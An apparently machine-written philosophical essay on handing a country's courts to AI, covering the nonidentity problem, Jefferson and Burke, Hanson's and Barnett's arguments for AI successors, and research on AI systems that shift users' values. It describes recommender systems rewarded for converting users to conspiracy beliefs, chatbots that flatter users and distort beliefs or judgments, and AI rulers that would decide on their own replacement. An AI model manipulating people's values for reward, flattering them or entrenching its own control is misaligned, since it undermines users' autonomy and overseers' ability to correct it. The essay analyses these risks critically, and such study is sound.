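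1. The engineer who met her husband while checking AI verdicts has a daughter in year five. Without the handover, the couple would not have met and the daughter would never have been born.
2. The AI systems keep taxes low by neglecting flood defences, and in year thirty a flood ruins the daughter's town. On an invented scale where 0 is a life barely worth living, her life scores 50. If the country had kept control, its twenty-five-year-olds would have been other people, with lives that scored 70.
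3. The daughter cannot complain that she would have had 70, because somebody else would have had it. Her own alternative was never to exist, and she is glad to be alive.
4. The handover gradually affects who meets whom and when couples conceive, until the same is true of nearly everyone born after the vote. Their lives are worse than other people's would have been, but the vote made none of them worse off.

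Very small changes in what people do can change who is born. *Persons in Prospect* describes people in the twenty-second century who read by candlelight. They would never have been born if their ancestors had showered less often, because the couplings that produced them would not have happened. In *The Further Future*, Parfit describes a community that adopts a risky energy policy. It enjoys a somewhat higher standard of living for two centuries, and then a catastrophe kills and injures thousands of people. The victims would never have lived if the community had chosen the safer policy.

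Many people think that what is bad must be bad for someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that this intuition seems to imply that people can do no wrong when their choices affect who will exist. Parfit rejected the intuition instead. He held that an outcome can be worse even though it is worse for nobody, if the people who live are worse off than the people who would have lived in their place. On this view, the voters can count the flood against the handover. *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* (2020) quotes a passage in which Parfit wonders whether policy debates should ignore the nonidentity problem, since he did not want it to make people care less about the distant effects of their choices.

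The non-identity problem may block later citizens' complaints about the original vote, but it doesn't block complaints about what anyone does afterwards to people who are already alive. Parfit says that a man who leaves a trap on his land is to blame if it maims a five-year-old ten years later, although the child did not exist when he set it. Without the trap, the child would still have existed and would have been unhurt. Later citizens can make the same kind of complaint. A man born in year three whom an AI-run court wrongly convicts in year twenty-eight would have existed whether or not the court got his case right. Citizens who ask for human judges in year thirty and are refused would also have existed if the request had been granted.

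Nilanjan Das and L. A. Paul have compared the non-identity problem with transformative choice. In both, the choice helps to produce the person whose verdict on it people will later want. The gladness of the engineer's daughter is therefore as little proof that the choice was right as a new mother's is. But the new mother chose for herself and remembers being the childless woman who made the choice, whereas the voters are choosing for somebody else. Pettigrew's weights are also little help here, because the voters share no memories or intentions with people who have not yet been born.

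### Debts and inheritances

Even if later people cannot say that a choice made them worse off, they may still object that earlier people had no right to make it for them. Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation has such a right over another in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He answered that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and take its fruits without owning it.

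Jefferson began with debt, imagining a generation that comes of age together at 21 and dies together 34 years later. At 21 they may borrow for 34 years and at 54 for only one, because any debt that outlived them would force their successors to work for the dead. Since real generations overlap, he asked instead how long it takes for half of the adults alive on the day of a contract to die. From French mortality tables he got 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19. He concluded that no debt should run longer than that, and that enforcing a law or constitution for longer is "an act of force and not of right".

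With the longer lives in the calculation above, half of the adults alive at the start are dead after thirty years instead of nineteen. A thirty-year handover would therefore just meet Jefferson's test, as long as it really ended. That is doubtful if by then nobody can write a budget or run a trial without AI. Jefferson also rejected the reply that successors can always repeal what they dislike. He argued that factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct repeal, so a law that expires is easier to manage than one that has to be repealed. On his reasoning, the handover should lapse every few years unless a new majority renews it, and the country should keep enough working judges and budget officials to make the lapse possible.

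In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, from February 1790, Madison replied that the living inherit improvements as well as the bare earth, and that if they take the benefit they owe something to the people who made them. A debt taken on to repel an invasion also benefits the unborn, and nineteen years may be too short to pay it off. He thought it fair to pass burdens to later generations if they did not exceed the benefits. He also feared that property would lose its value as each expiry date approached, and that a constitution revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age. He preferred to infer consent from silence, so that established laws bind newcomers who do not object. He still welcomed Jefferson's principle as a curb on unjust or unnecessary burdens.

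A voter might defend the handover as the kind of debt Madison had in mind, since her generation goes through the disruption and her grandchildren get courts without a backlog. But Madison's generations could repay each other in money, while voters and their grandchildren have no comparable way to measure a share in governing. Madison also treated silence as consent, and that argument fails if the handover is irreversible. Silence suggests consent only when an objection could change something, and it suggests very little when people were raised to see nothing to object to.

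Edmund Burke published the rival view in the same year, in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He described the state as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. He compared each generation's hold on its institutions to that of a tenant for life, who may repair the house but must not leave it in ruins for the next tenant. On this view, voters have no right to give away self-government, because it also belongs to past and future generations.

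Jefferson and Burke are usually opponents, but both give reasons against a handover that later people could not undo. In Jefferson's view, the voters have no authority over their successors, and in Burke's, they would be giving away something they hold in trust. Jefferson's word "usufruct" already contains some of Burke's idea, since someone with a usufruct must not ruin the property. According to *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution*, the American founders mostly held a similar belief, that the earth belongs in some sense to humankind as a whole.

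Jefferson and Burke differ more over a handover that can be reversed. Jefferson would let each generation run its courts as it pleases during its own time, while Burke would want very strong grounds for breaking with an old institution. Jefferson would also reject an unamendable law against any future handover, since it binds successors just as an irreversible handover does. Once AI-run courts were long established, Burke's view, like Cohen's conservatism, would protect them too. But Burke also thought that a state with no means of change cannot preserve itself, so he could hardly have approved of making either human or AI control of the courts permanent.

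### Being glad that one's ancestors lost

Some people doubt that the voters' values deserve so much care. Hardly anyone today wishes that their ancestors' views on slavery had prevailed, and few Swiss citizens would restore the result of the 1959 referendum, which denied women the vote in federal elections. If earlier generations were so often wrong, the present one is probably wrong about something too, and perhaps it should be glad to let its descendants' values replace its own.

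The weakness of the argument from moral progress is that present people judge the past by present values. Suppose a society's values sit on a line and move one step left or right each generation, depending on a coin toss. Four generations ago, they were on average 1.5 steps from where they are now, and sixteen generations ago about 3.1 steps. If people rate earlier values by how close they are to their own, history will look to them like a gradual approach to the truth, even though the changes were random. Future values will drift away from theirs by the same average distances, so the future will look like decline.

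The economist Robin Hanson has made a similar point in recorded conversations about AI, which the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. In one, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argued that an ordinary ancient Greek would see a lot of good in the modern world once the shock had worn off, and that most people from the past would, on reflection, endorse changes such as the end of slavery. Hanson listed changes that they would mourn: people no longer worship their gods, defer to their elders or honour their family lines, and they care more about romance than family duty. Mowshowitz replied that much ancient worship was practical, and that a Greek who learned he no longer needed Apollo's help would not miss him. Hanson doubted that ancient attitudes to marriage, war or death were so practical. He also thought that arguments rarely change values, and that people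 mostly go along with the world as it changes around them.

Each of them seems right about some cases. The judgment against slavery doesn't rest only on present values, because enslaved people opposed it at the time, though nobody counted their opinion. Swiss women in 1959 are a similar case. It would be much harder to show this way that the decline of family duty was progress, since many of the people it affected would have called it a loss. The argument from moral progress therefore gives voters reason to expect that some of their values are mistaken, especially where the people who suffer from them have no say. But it doesn't give them reason to think that any particular change will correct the mistake. If AI-run courts fairly treated a minority that juries had always despised, and members of that minority had been saying so for years, the voters would have evidence of progress that did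 not depend on what citizens felt in year twelve.

### Change that would happen without AI

In his blog post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson argues that people exaggerate the difference between a future with AI and any other distant future. He assumes that human cultures are very malleable, that they have changed at a rate that roughly follows technology and the economy, and that this rate will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, people's descendants will soon have very different values with or without AI. Those descendants may also live alongside the older generation and have more power than it does. Hanson grants that the scenario that most worries people, in which a single AI system improves itself and takes over, would happen faster and would be less likely to preserve the property of obsolete humans. But he asks whether it can matter so much that the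 new minds come from metal and mathematics instead of parents.

Hanson's assumptions would undermine the table for the invented country, in which values stay the same if people keep control. At fifty times today's pace, thirty years would bring as much cultural change as 1,500 years at the present rate. The voters would then be choosing between two kinds of change, and the score of 60 for keeping control would be out of date long before year thirty. The criticism is fair, but the fiftyfold increase is a forecast, and a country whose values changed at only twice today's pace could still correct itself as it went along.

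Hanson also says that most people in the past would have voted against most of the changes since their time, had they understood what was coming. He fears that a public that can now picture the future more vividly will stop one change after another until progress ends. According to Lantz, Hanson compares this to people in 1960 deciding what all future computers could be like. But his premises could equally support the opposite policy, because someone who expects ordinary cultural drift to produce a future she would find worthless has a reason to slow it down, with or without AI. Hanson's answer is partly that people who chose what to become should, in fairness, let their descendants choose as well. That is a good reason not to fix future values, but a handover to AI could also deny descendants that choice.

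### AI systems as children

Hanson goes further in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), where he says that future human-level AI systems will literally be people's descendants. He uses "genes" for anything in a person that shapes how she and her descendants behave, and he says most of it has been cultural for ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AI systems tendencies to value things like laughter, friendship, law and democracy, and those systems will pass the tendencies on to the systems they help build. He compares people who oppose this to someone who wants to keep everybody on Earth in case people in space come to dominate. Until someone leaves Earth, those supposed rivals are just descendants who might live in space.

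This definition of descent is very broad. A foreign state that copied the invented country's constitution would count as that country's descendant, but few voters would see this as a reason to let the foreign state run their courts. Hanson also appeals to natural selection, which does not favour people who put their own generation ahead of later ones, but that doesn't settle what people ought to value.

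Matthew Barnett (2025) makes the comparison with children on moral grounds in a forum post, *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind in which humans lose most of their share of wealth and influence but keep their lives and rights. He says European aristocrats lost their dominance during the Industrial Revolution, yet many of them prospered individually. Parents let their children grow up, gain legal freedoms and become powerful. If an AI system has the same mental capacities, Barnett sees no reason to refuse it the same freedoms merely because it isn't biological. He accepts that caution is sensible for now, because people have vast experience of how children turn out and very little of how AI systems do. He therefore wants to extend freedoms gradually. In a later comment, he calls a voluntary transfer of power to AI probably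 good, or at least neutral.

One reader objected to this line of argument in a comment on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, a post about the same aristocrats, saying that if people change themselves to value whoever ends up in control, any takeover becomes desirable by definition, and they might as well learn to be happy with anything. The reader added that whoever takes over is usually glad to have done so, and asked whether the new rulers would care about humans as well. This is a strong objection to relying on a wider moral outlook that people would acquire along the way. It doesn't affect Barnett's main argument, that AI systems with the right kind of mind already have a claim that present values should recognise.

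That argument depends on whether AI successors would inherit anything that people care about. Katja Grace, another of Hanson's partners in Lantz's account, thinks human values can vary only so far because humans are a particular kind of animal, while an AI system could value anything. Hanson replied that anthropology shows how far human values vary, and that companies will give AI systems human-like values because such products sell. Barnett, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, adds that AI systems learn from human data and so will probably share human social and moral concepts. But they could share these concepts without caring about them, just as a swindler can understand fairness and still cheat. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* makes a related criticism of people who treat future AI systems as morally worthy simply because they have goals.

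The comparison with children would have a further weakness even if AI systems inherited human concerns perfectly. Jefferson could give every generation its turn because he could count on the previous one to die. Children who take over from their parents are later replaced by their own children. An AI system that runs a country's courts has no natural lifespan, so it could keep its original values until somebody replaced it. After the handover, the AI systems themselves would have a large part in deciding when that happened.

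Earlier generations left their successors this power to revise. The Swiss, for example, could vote again on women's suffrage. The power was limited, since nobody chose the spread of farming and most people who have ever lived had no vote on anything. But their rulers needed their work and obedience, and grandchildren could refuse what their grandparents had accepted. Barnett's word "voluntary" covers the people who vote for a handover and the companies that sign contracts with AI systems, but not citizens born later who would like to vote the other way.

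### When a technology changes the standards for judging it

Some philosophers of technology study how inventions alter the morality by which people judge them, a process that Tsjalling Swierstra and others call technomoral change. The contraceptive pill, for example, separated sex from pregnancy, and some rules based on that connection then lost their purpose. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023), by John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra, sorts such effects into three domains: how people make moral decisions, how they relate to one another and how they perceive situations.

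The mechanisms Danaher and Sætra list could all operate in a country with AI-run courts, even if nobody argued against human judges. They include added options and changes in what a decision costs. Once an AI verdict takes an hour and costs almost nothing, someone who insists on a human judge is asking her neighbours to pay for a luxury, and exercising what used to be a right begins to look selfish. Relationships also change, because the losing party no longer has a judge to face or blame. And if people get used to seeing each case as a probability of guilt, a defendant's wish to tell his story may seem irrelevant.

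People's values can change while the words they use for them stay the same. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra, argues that moral concepts shape a technology's effects, and gives the example of "brain death", whose moral implications became clear only as it interacted with new medical technologies. The meaning of "a fair hearing" might change in the same way. At the vote it means that a judge listens to both sides, and by year fifteen it could mean that the verdict is accurate. A survey that asked people at both times whether they valued a fair hearing would miss this change. Researchers who want to detect it should ask about particular practices, such as whether a defendant should be able to speak to the person who decides his case.

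Voters have no single historical pattern to extrapolate from. In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, Steffen Steinert and his co-authors examined four episodes of radical moral change in which technology played a notable part, and found several mechanisms behind them, though also some general patterns. Swierstra, Marianne Boenink and Dirk Stemerding recommend judging in advance with techno-moral scenarios, which are stories that follow a technology and the surrounding morality through several stages as each changes the other. This method avoids assuming that present morality will stay fixed.

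The voters could commission two such scenarios, one for each course, written as newspapers from year thirty. The first might include a letter from a young woman who finds it odd that people once trusted tired judges with prison sentences, and the second a letter from a man whose appeal has waited six years. The writers would be present-day people guessing about the future, but the voters could see which of their commitments the handover is likely to wear away. They could then decide, before the vote, which of those commitments to write into the law.

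## What happens when the AI system itself changes the values?

In scenarios like these, values shift as a side effect of faster verdicts. An AI system might also change people's values because the change improves its own results. Developers train many systems to get clicks or good ratings from users, and a system can get more of them by serving users better or by making users easier to please. Such a system may learn from millions of users which changes leave people most content. A baby also changes what its parents value, but without that kind of training.

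In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who, for the sake of her health, asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. The assistant is then in much the same position as the wife of Parfit's Russian. But suppose its developers had trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It might have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. Alice would then eat badly and feel content about it, which would horrify the Alice who made the first request.

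### A model in which the person can change

The usual mathematics of training leaves out the possibility that the AI system changes people's values. At each step the system takes an action, the world changes, and a reward function scores the result. Training pushes the system towards actions that earn the highest total score. The reward function represents what people want, and it stays the same throughout.

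Carroll and colleagues instead give a person a separate reward function for each "cognitive state" she might be in, meaning all the beliefs, moods, preferences and anything else in her mind that affects her scores. The system's actions can move her from one state to another, so the same step may have two different scores. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single plan is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The invented country's vote is ambiguous in this sense because keeping control is best by the earlier values and handing it over is best by the later ones.

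Their main example is Bob, whose recommender system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts as a sceptic and scores the first conspiracy theory at −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, who scores each further one at 100. If the system stops, he goes back to being a sceptic. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0, and that the system adds up the score Bob gives at each moment:

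- over one step, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100
- over two steps, it earns −100 + 100 = 0
- over three steps, it earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100
- over ten steps, it earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800

Over any period longer than two steps, the system gets a higher total reward by turning Bob into a believer, although he would have objected at the start. This incentive is enough, even if the system has no intention of misleading him.

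Most people would say that the believer's scores shouldn't count. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can describe a case where the influence looks desirable. Suppose the system instead pushes a reluctant beginner into piano practice, which she hates at first and then loves. Her scores could be identical to Bob's. People can't distinguish manipulation from good teaching by the scores alone, so they have to judge on other grounds.

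### Eight ways to add up the scores

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, or rules for scoring a system's behaviour when the person's own scores can change. The table shows the result of applying each rule to Bob over ten steps, with doing nothing still scored at 0.

| Objective | Scores that count | Bob starts as a sceptic | Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | The ones he starts with | Never show conspiracy theories | Always show them |
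| Final | The ones he ends with | Always | Always |
| Moment-by-moment | The ones he has at each step | Always | Always |
| Natural drift | The ones he would have had at each step without the system | Never | Once, then never |
| Constrained | The ones he has at each step, but the system must leave his values to develop as they would without it | Never | Never |
| Myopic | The ones he has now, looking one step ahead | Never | Always |
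| Privileged | Those of one state chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Every-function | All that he could come to have, each of which must rate the plan at least as high as doing nothing | Never | Never |

The initial objective corresponds to the before-the-change standpoint, and the final objective to the after-the-change standpoint. The privileged objective can correspond to the idealized-observer standpoint if the chosen state is ideal. The model follows a single person, so it has no equivalent of the cross-generational standpoint, although Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could also represent a society's changing combined preferences.

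The initial objective can lock a person into his old values, although it seems safe because the system gains nothing by changing the scores it is judged by. If Bob was a believer when developers recorded his preferences, the system will keep him one, and will convert him again if he drifts back to scepticism by chance. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learned his preferences when he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may go on encouraging them even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again every few months wouldn't necessarily help, because if the chatbot has kept him in the same state, he may repeat his earlier answer.

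A system that follows a person's initial scores may still change that person's values. Carroll and colleagues adapt one of Parfit's cases to describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, which is the best outcome by his starting scores. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores every further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because only the starting scores count. The example works however unpleasant the poet's life is, so there is no limit to how bad the result could be for him.

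The final objective has the opposite fault, since it ignores all the person's earlier values. A system following it would convert Bob even if it had only one step, because Bob would approve once he believed. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots resembles this objective. People compare a chatbot's answers after reading them, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. A chatbot can then do well by flattering readers, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward information. The resemblance depends on some simplifying assumptions, but flattery by chatbots is well documented.

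Recommender systems that learn from clicks over a long period are closer to the moment-by-moment objective, which rewards converting Bob at a loss. Making such a system myopic removes the reward for slow manipulation, but some harmful influence works immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, and a system that looks only one step ahead doesn't account for that loss. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning periods. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of planning period is guaranteed to remove the incentive to influence people.

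The natural-drift and constrained objectives compare the person with what she would have become without the system. This allows for ordinary changes of mind, such as Charlie's doubts about his habits of thought. But it gives up on helping people improve more than they would have on their own, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapist. Natural drift doesn't protect Derek either. He would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the objective scores outcomes by that ambition, and the assistant still pushes him into poetry. The constrained objective would protect him, because it forbids the system to alter how his values develop. But in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only plan it permits is to do nothing.

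The privileged objective works well if somebody picks the right state, and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal of this type. But people disagree about which state is the right one, a difficulty that every standpoint so far has shared. Derek's case also shows that a system that maximises a chosen state's scores may even move the person out of that state.

### Giving every set of values a veto

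Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is the every-function objective. A plan qualifies only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. The system must then choose a qualifying plan that no other qualifying plan improves on, meaning that no other scores at least as high under all the reward functions and higher under at least one. Unlike the constrained objective, this allows a system to change people's values. For example, a maths tutor may change what a pupil cares about, provided that having the tutor is at least as good as having no tutor by the pupil's original values and by any others she could come to have.

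The rule often permits nothing except inaction. Bob the sceptic vetoes every conspiracy theory, and the believer's enthusiasm can't override him. That is the right result for Bob, but the same veto can keep someone in a bad state. If a system could turn a woman into someone who despised doctors, that possible self would count, and its scores could block a reminder about a vaccination she wants. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very cautious, and add that if a system has no unambiguously good action available, its developers should reconsider whether to build it.

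Carroll and colleagues tested all eight objectives under generous assumptions. They supposed that developers already know every reward function a person could have and how each action would change that person, whereas real developers would have to estimate all of this from behaviour and feedback. They reasonably argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with full knowledge of people's preferences. Their examples are small and invented, so they show that an objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously hopeful that AI systems might make acceptable trade-offs, since people help friends whose preferences change without any theory of how to do it.

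### Scoring the country year by year

Suppose the government of the invented country asks an AI system to recommend whichever course scores higher, and the system uses the moment-by-moment objective. Over the thirty years, keeping control averages 60 and handing over averages 66.7, so the system would recommend the handover. Bykvist's rule gave the same averages when it counted the handover's first ten years. Unlike Pettigrew's weighted average, the moment-by-moment objective lets each year's citizens judge only their own year, so the voters have no say over years eleven to thirty.

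With this objective, the further ahead the system looks, the more likely it is to recommend the handover, and with it the change in citizens' values. Over fifteen years, the handover averages (10 × 40 + 5 × 80) ÷ 15 ≈ 53.3, less than the 60 without it, so the system would advise against it. At twenty years the two courses tie at 60, and over any longer period the handover wins. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two sets of values and a one-way change from the first to the second. If the average score per step that the system can earn after the change is clearly higher than the best it could earn without the change, then over a long enough period every plan that maximises the moment-by-moment total includes the change. The country meets this condition because 80 is more than 60.

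The every-function rule has the opposite result. Keeping control counts as doing nothing, and the earlier values score it at 60 and the handover at 40, so the handover fails the first test and only keeping control is permitted. The later citizens' preference for the handover makes no difference, however strong it is.

The rule also protects changes that have already been made. In the neighbouring country, doing nothing means leaving the AI-run courts in place, so the rule blocks a return to human judges, just as judging by present values did.

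The rule is more useful for revising a proposal than for choosing between two fixed ones. Suppose AI systems drafted the verdicts, human judges could overturn them, and this arrangement scored 65 by the earlier values and 50 by the later ones. Keeping control as it is scores 60 and 30, so the arrangement is better by both sets of values, and the voters could adopt it without deciding whose values count.

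### Limits on how far a system may shift people

Carroll and colleagues leave developers with a choice between a rule that is usually too cautious and a judgment about which influence is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran (2026) look for a middle course in *Constructive Alignment*, a machine ethics workshop paper. They object that the every-function rule would often recommend inaction, since inaction always passes its test. They also think that systems that structure people's attention and choices inevitably affect what those people want. They therefore propose letting systems influence people up to a limit.

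The proposal, which they call bounded influence, has three parts.

1. Choose a baseline for how the person's preferences would develop otherwise. For a recommender system, this might be minimal intervention. For an educational system, it might be what happens with a human tutor.
2. At each step, measure the gap between her expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under the baseline. The gap must never exceed a fixed cap.
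3. Add up the gaps over the whole period. The total must not exceed a fixed budget.

Suppose a citizen's interest in public decisions would stay at 8 out of 10 without an AI adviser, but falls by half a point a month with one. The gap between the two levels is 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 in the first six months. It would exceed a cap of 2 in the fifth month, and the sum of the gaps would exceed a budget of 10 in the sixth, when it reaches 10.5. Developers could then stop or change the adviser before she loses all interest.

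Some details need more work. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as limiting the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap, so a very slow shift would eventually exceed it and a fast one could pass if it stayed small. The budget counts a lasting gap again at every step. This sensibly treats a permanent change as more serious than a brief one, but a steady gap of 0.1 would use up a budget of 10 in a hundred months, so a thirty-year handover would need a budget set for its length. Because the measure compares expected preferences, it can also miss influence that could push someone in either direction. An adviser that made a citizen equally likely to become a fervent nationalist or a fervent opponent of nationalism might leave her expected view unchanged and so show no gap.

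Kanwal and Tran combine bounded influence with four other limits. The system should not set a person's short-term wants against her deeper commitments, and it should not worsen factual errors that shape her preferences. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. Finally, what happened should not go against her preferences at the end of the period. The pill that made everyone glad to have taken it would pass this last test, so the other limits have to exclude it.

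They leave open how large the cap or budget should be, how to measure distance between preferences and who should choose the baseline. They admit that a baseline of no intervention can preserve harm, for example when addiction or discrimination shaped what somebody wants. Their framework is a sketch that nobody has yet tested on real users, but it turns a vague worry about influence into quantities that a regulator could ask a company to report.

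The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is acceptable. Callard's music student may change a great deal over several years, while the patient in Rawls's example loses a single philosophical belief, yet few people would object more to the student's change. Nora Ammann's *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change*, which Carroll and colleagues cite, is about when such changes are legitimate. Their model can't answer that question because it includes the values a person ends up with and the scores those values give, but not whether she was persuaded or tricked. They suggest an extension that would help, in which reward functions could also score the move from one set of values to another. A person could then object to being changed by flattery and welcome being changed by argument. The system might influence those scores too, but Alice could at least record that she didn't want to be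 soothed.

### What Claude's users rated highly

The model shows that training on people's approval could reward harmful influence. To see whether real users approve of such influence, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for evidence in conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

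Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might press her, without her noticing, to rank economic needs above the environment. Or she might ask it to write her comment to the planners, and the comment might not express her view. The second case is closest to a change in values. Transcripts rarely show what a user's values are, so the researchers mainly measured potential for disempowerment, for example whether users handed moral judgments over to the chatbot.

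The study covered 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95 percent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's. For each of the three kinds, fewer than one conversation in a thousand was rated severe. The most common was severe potential to distort beliefs about reality, at 0.076 percent. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily.

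About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1 percent of those on software development. In the cases that concerned value judgments, users typically asked whether they or someone close to them had behaved badly. The chatbot gave a firm verdict, such as calling a partner manipulative, and users seldom pushed back. A person might gradually adopt somebody else's standards in this way without ever deciding to.

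Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had been realised, such as a user saying she regretted sending a message the chatbot had written. They found signs of distorted action in 0.018 percent of the conversations (roughly 270) and of distorted belief in 0.048 percent (roughly 720). They found no realised distortion of value judgments in this sample.

To see what users approved of, they turned to a separate set of over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which the user had clicked a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, for all three kinds. The pattern changed once there were signs that the harm had happened:

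- Where users had acted on the chatbot's judgments or its scripts, approval fell well below the average.
- Where users had adopted false beliefs, approval stayed above it.

The second group resembles Bob after his conversion. In the December sample, most users who had adopted a false belief kept believing it, and some thanked the chatbot for opening their eyes. A company that trained its system only on thumbs-up ratings would reward it for these conversations.

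The low ratings in the first group are weaker evidence than they seem. Sharma and colleagues identified realised distortions of judgment and action partly by looking for expressions of regret, and people who express regret are likely to click thumbs-down. This method would miss users who acted on a bad script and stayed pleased with it, or who regretted it but never came back to say so. For false beliefs, the researchers looked for signs that the user had accepted or acted on them, which doesn't require regret. The difference in ratings between the groups may therefore partly reflect how the researchers found the cases.

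The study also covers only one company's chatbot, and users chose whether to rate a conversation, so the rated ones may over-represent problems. Each rating applies to an entire conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a less accommodating reply. The researchers looked at single conversations and did not follow people over time. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during the year, especially from about June 2025. The timing roughly matched the release of new Claude models, but the rise was gradual, and a change in who gave ratings might also explain it.

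High ratings don't automatically shape a chatbot, because companies use other signals in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people would favour and that developers use to score a chatbot during training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw disempowering answers from a chatbot, collected 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select the best ones. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, neither amplified nor corrected the users' apparent taste for such answers. The program that classified the answers was noisy, so the true effect could differ.

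The definition of disempowerment treats a person's own values as the standard for her judgments, so it works when a chatbot talks her into something she doesn't really believe. Its implications are less clear for a citizen who has used AI systems for twelve years and now sincerely cares less about public decisions, because her judgments fit her current values but not the ones she had at the vote. Sharma and colleagues do warn that small distortions can accumulate until people live in circumstances that don't reflect what they valued, and they connect this with gradual disempowerment.

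### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

Transcripts can't show what users valued before they opened the chatbot, but researchers can ask people in an experiment. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) did this with 200 American adults in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. Each participant read three real dilemmas that people had posted online for advice. For each one, they wrote advice and then filled in a questionnaire about values. In one of the dilemmas, a person must choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner wants to live. In another, a young man who looks after a disabled sibling has signed a lease two hours away.

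The conditions differed only during the second dilemma. Fifty people discussed it with ChatGPT, fifty with Claude and fifty with Gemini, for up to ten minutes. The remaining fifty read a fixed AI-written text that set out the considerations already in the dilemma. The researchers told the chatbots to act as thinking partners and not to recommend a course of action or argue for any value. They named no values in the instructions.

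The questionnaire asked people to rate, from 1 to 6, how much they resembled various described characters. The researchers used the answers to calculate how much weight each person gave to personal concerns, such as achievement and independence, relative to social ones, such as tradition and care for others. After the conversations, all three chatbot groups had moved towards personal concerns compared with the group that read the text, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. These are small-to-medium effects, about as large as those in earlier experiments that openly set out to change people's values. Most of the movement came from what the questionnaire calls self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. Ratings of concern for others hardly fell, but were lower relative to those of other values.

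The difference had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot. Rahman and colleagues compare the effect to a magnet briefly deflecting a compass needle. This fits the evidence that people's underlying values usually change over years, while the values they have most in mind vary with the situation.

The experiment doesn't show that the chatbots passed on their own values. Rahman and colleagues suggest a link to earlier findings that AI models lean towards the values of rich Western countries, but they didn't test that explanation. People who talked to a chatbot also spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma and had to send several messages about it. Thinking harder about someone else's career might be enough to bring achievement to mind, and the study had no group that discussed the dilemma with another person. It also used other people's problems,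 so it can't show what happens when people make decisions about their own lives.

Satisfaction surveys would have given a country no warning of such influence, because participants who liked their chatbot more were not detectably more affected by it. A government that looked only for growing uniformity among its citizens would also have missed the shift, because the participants' average moved but they didn't end up with more similar advice or more similar rankings of values.

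A short-lived shift in values can still decide a vote. If many citizens discuss a referendum with a chatbot the evening before, the values they bring to the polling station may differ slightly from those they held all year. Anyone using the before-the-change standpoint then has to specify which of these sets of values they mean. Voters could reduce the problem by writing down what they care about some weeks earlier and rereading it before they decide.

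Other trials found longer-lasting effects when a chatbot was instructed to persuade. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments shifted those judgments for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. As in the newer study, people rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as similarly likeable and convincing. The experiment measured judgments about particular cases, which may be easier to change than the values behind them.

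Trials of longer use have mostly measured well-being rather than changes in users' values. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of repeated AI use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, and neither found lasting benefits for well-being. Well-being scores also have the weakness that Paul and Healy identified in ratings by people whose values may have changed.

Kanwal and Tran report a related test in which randomly chosen people gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections. These people followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. Such a test estimates what people would be like without the system, which is the baseline many of the formal proposals require, but it works only while some people can still do without the system.

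## What does each standpoint say about handing control to AI?

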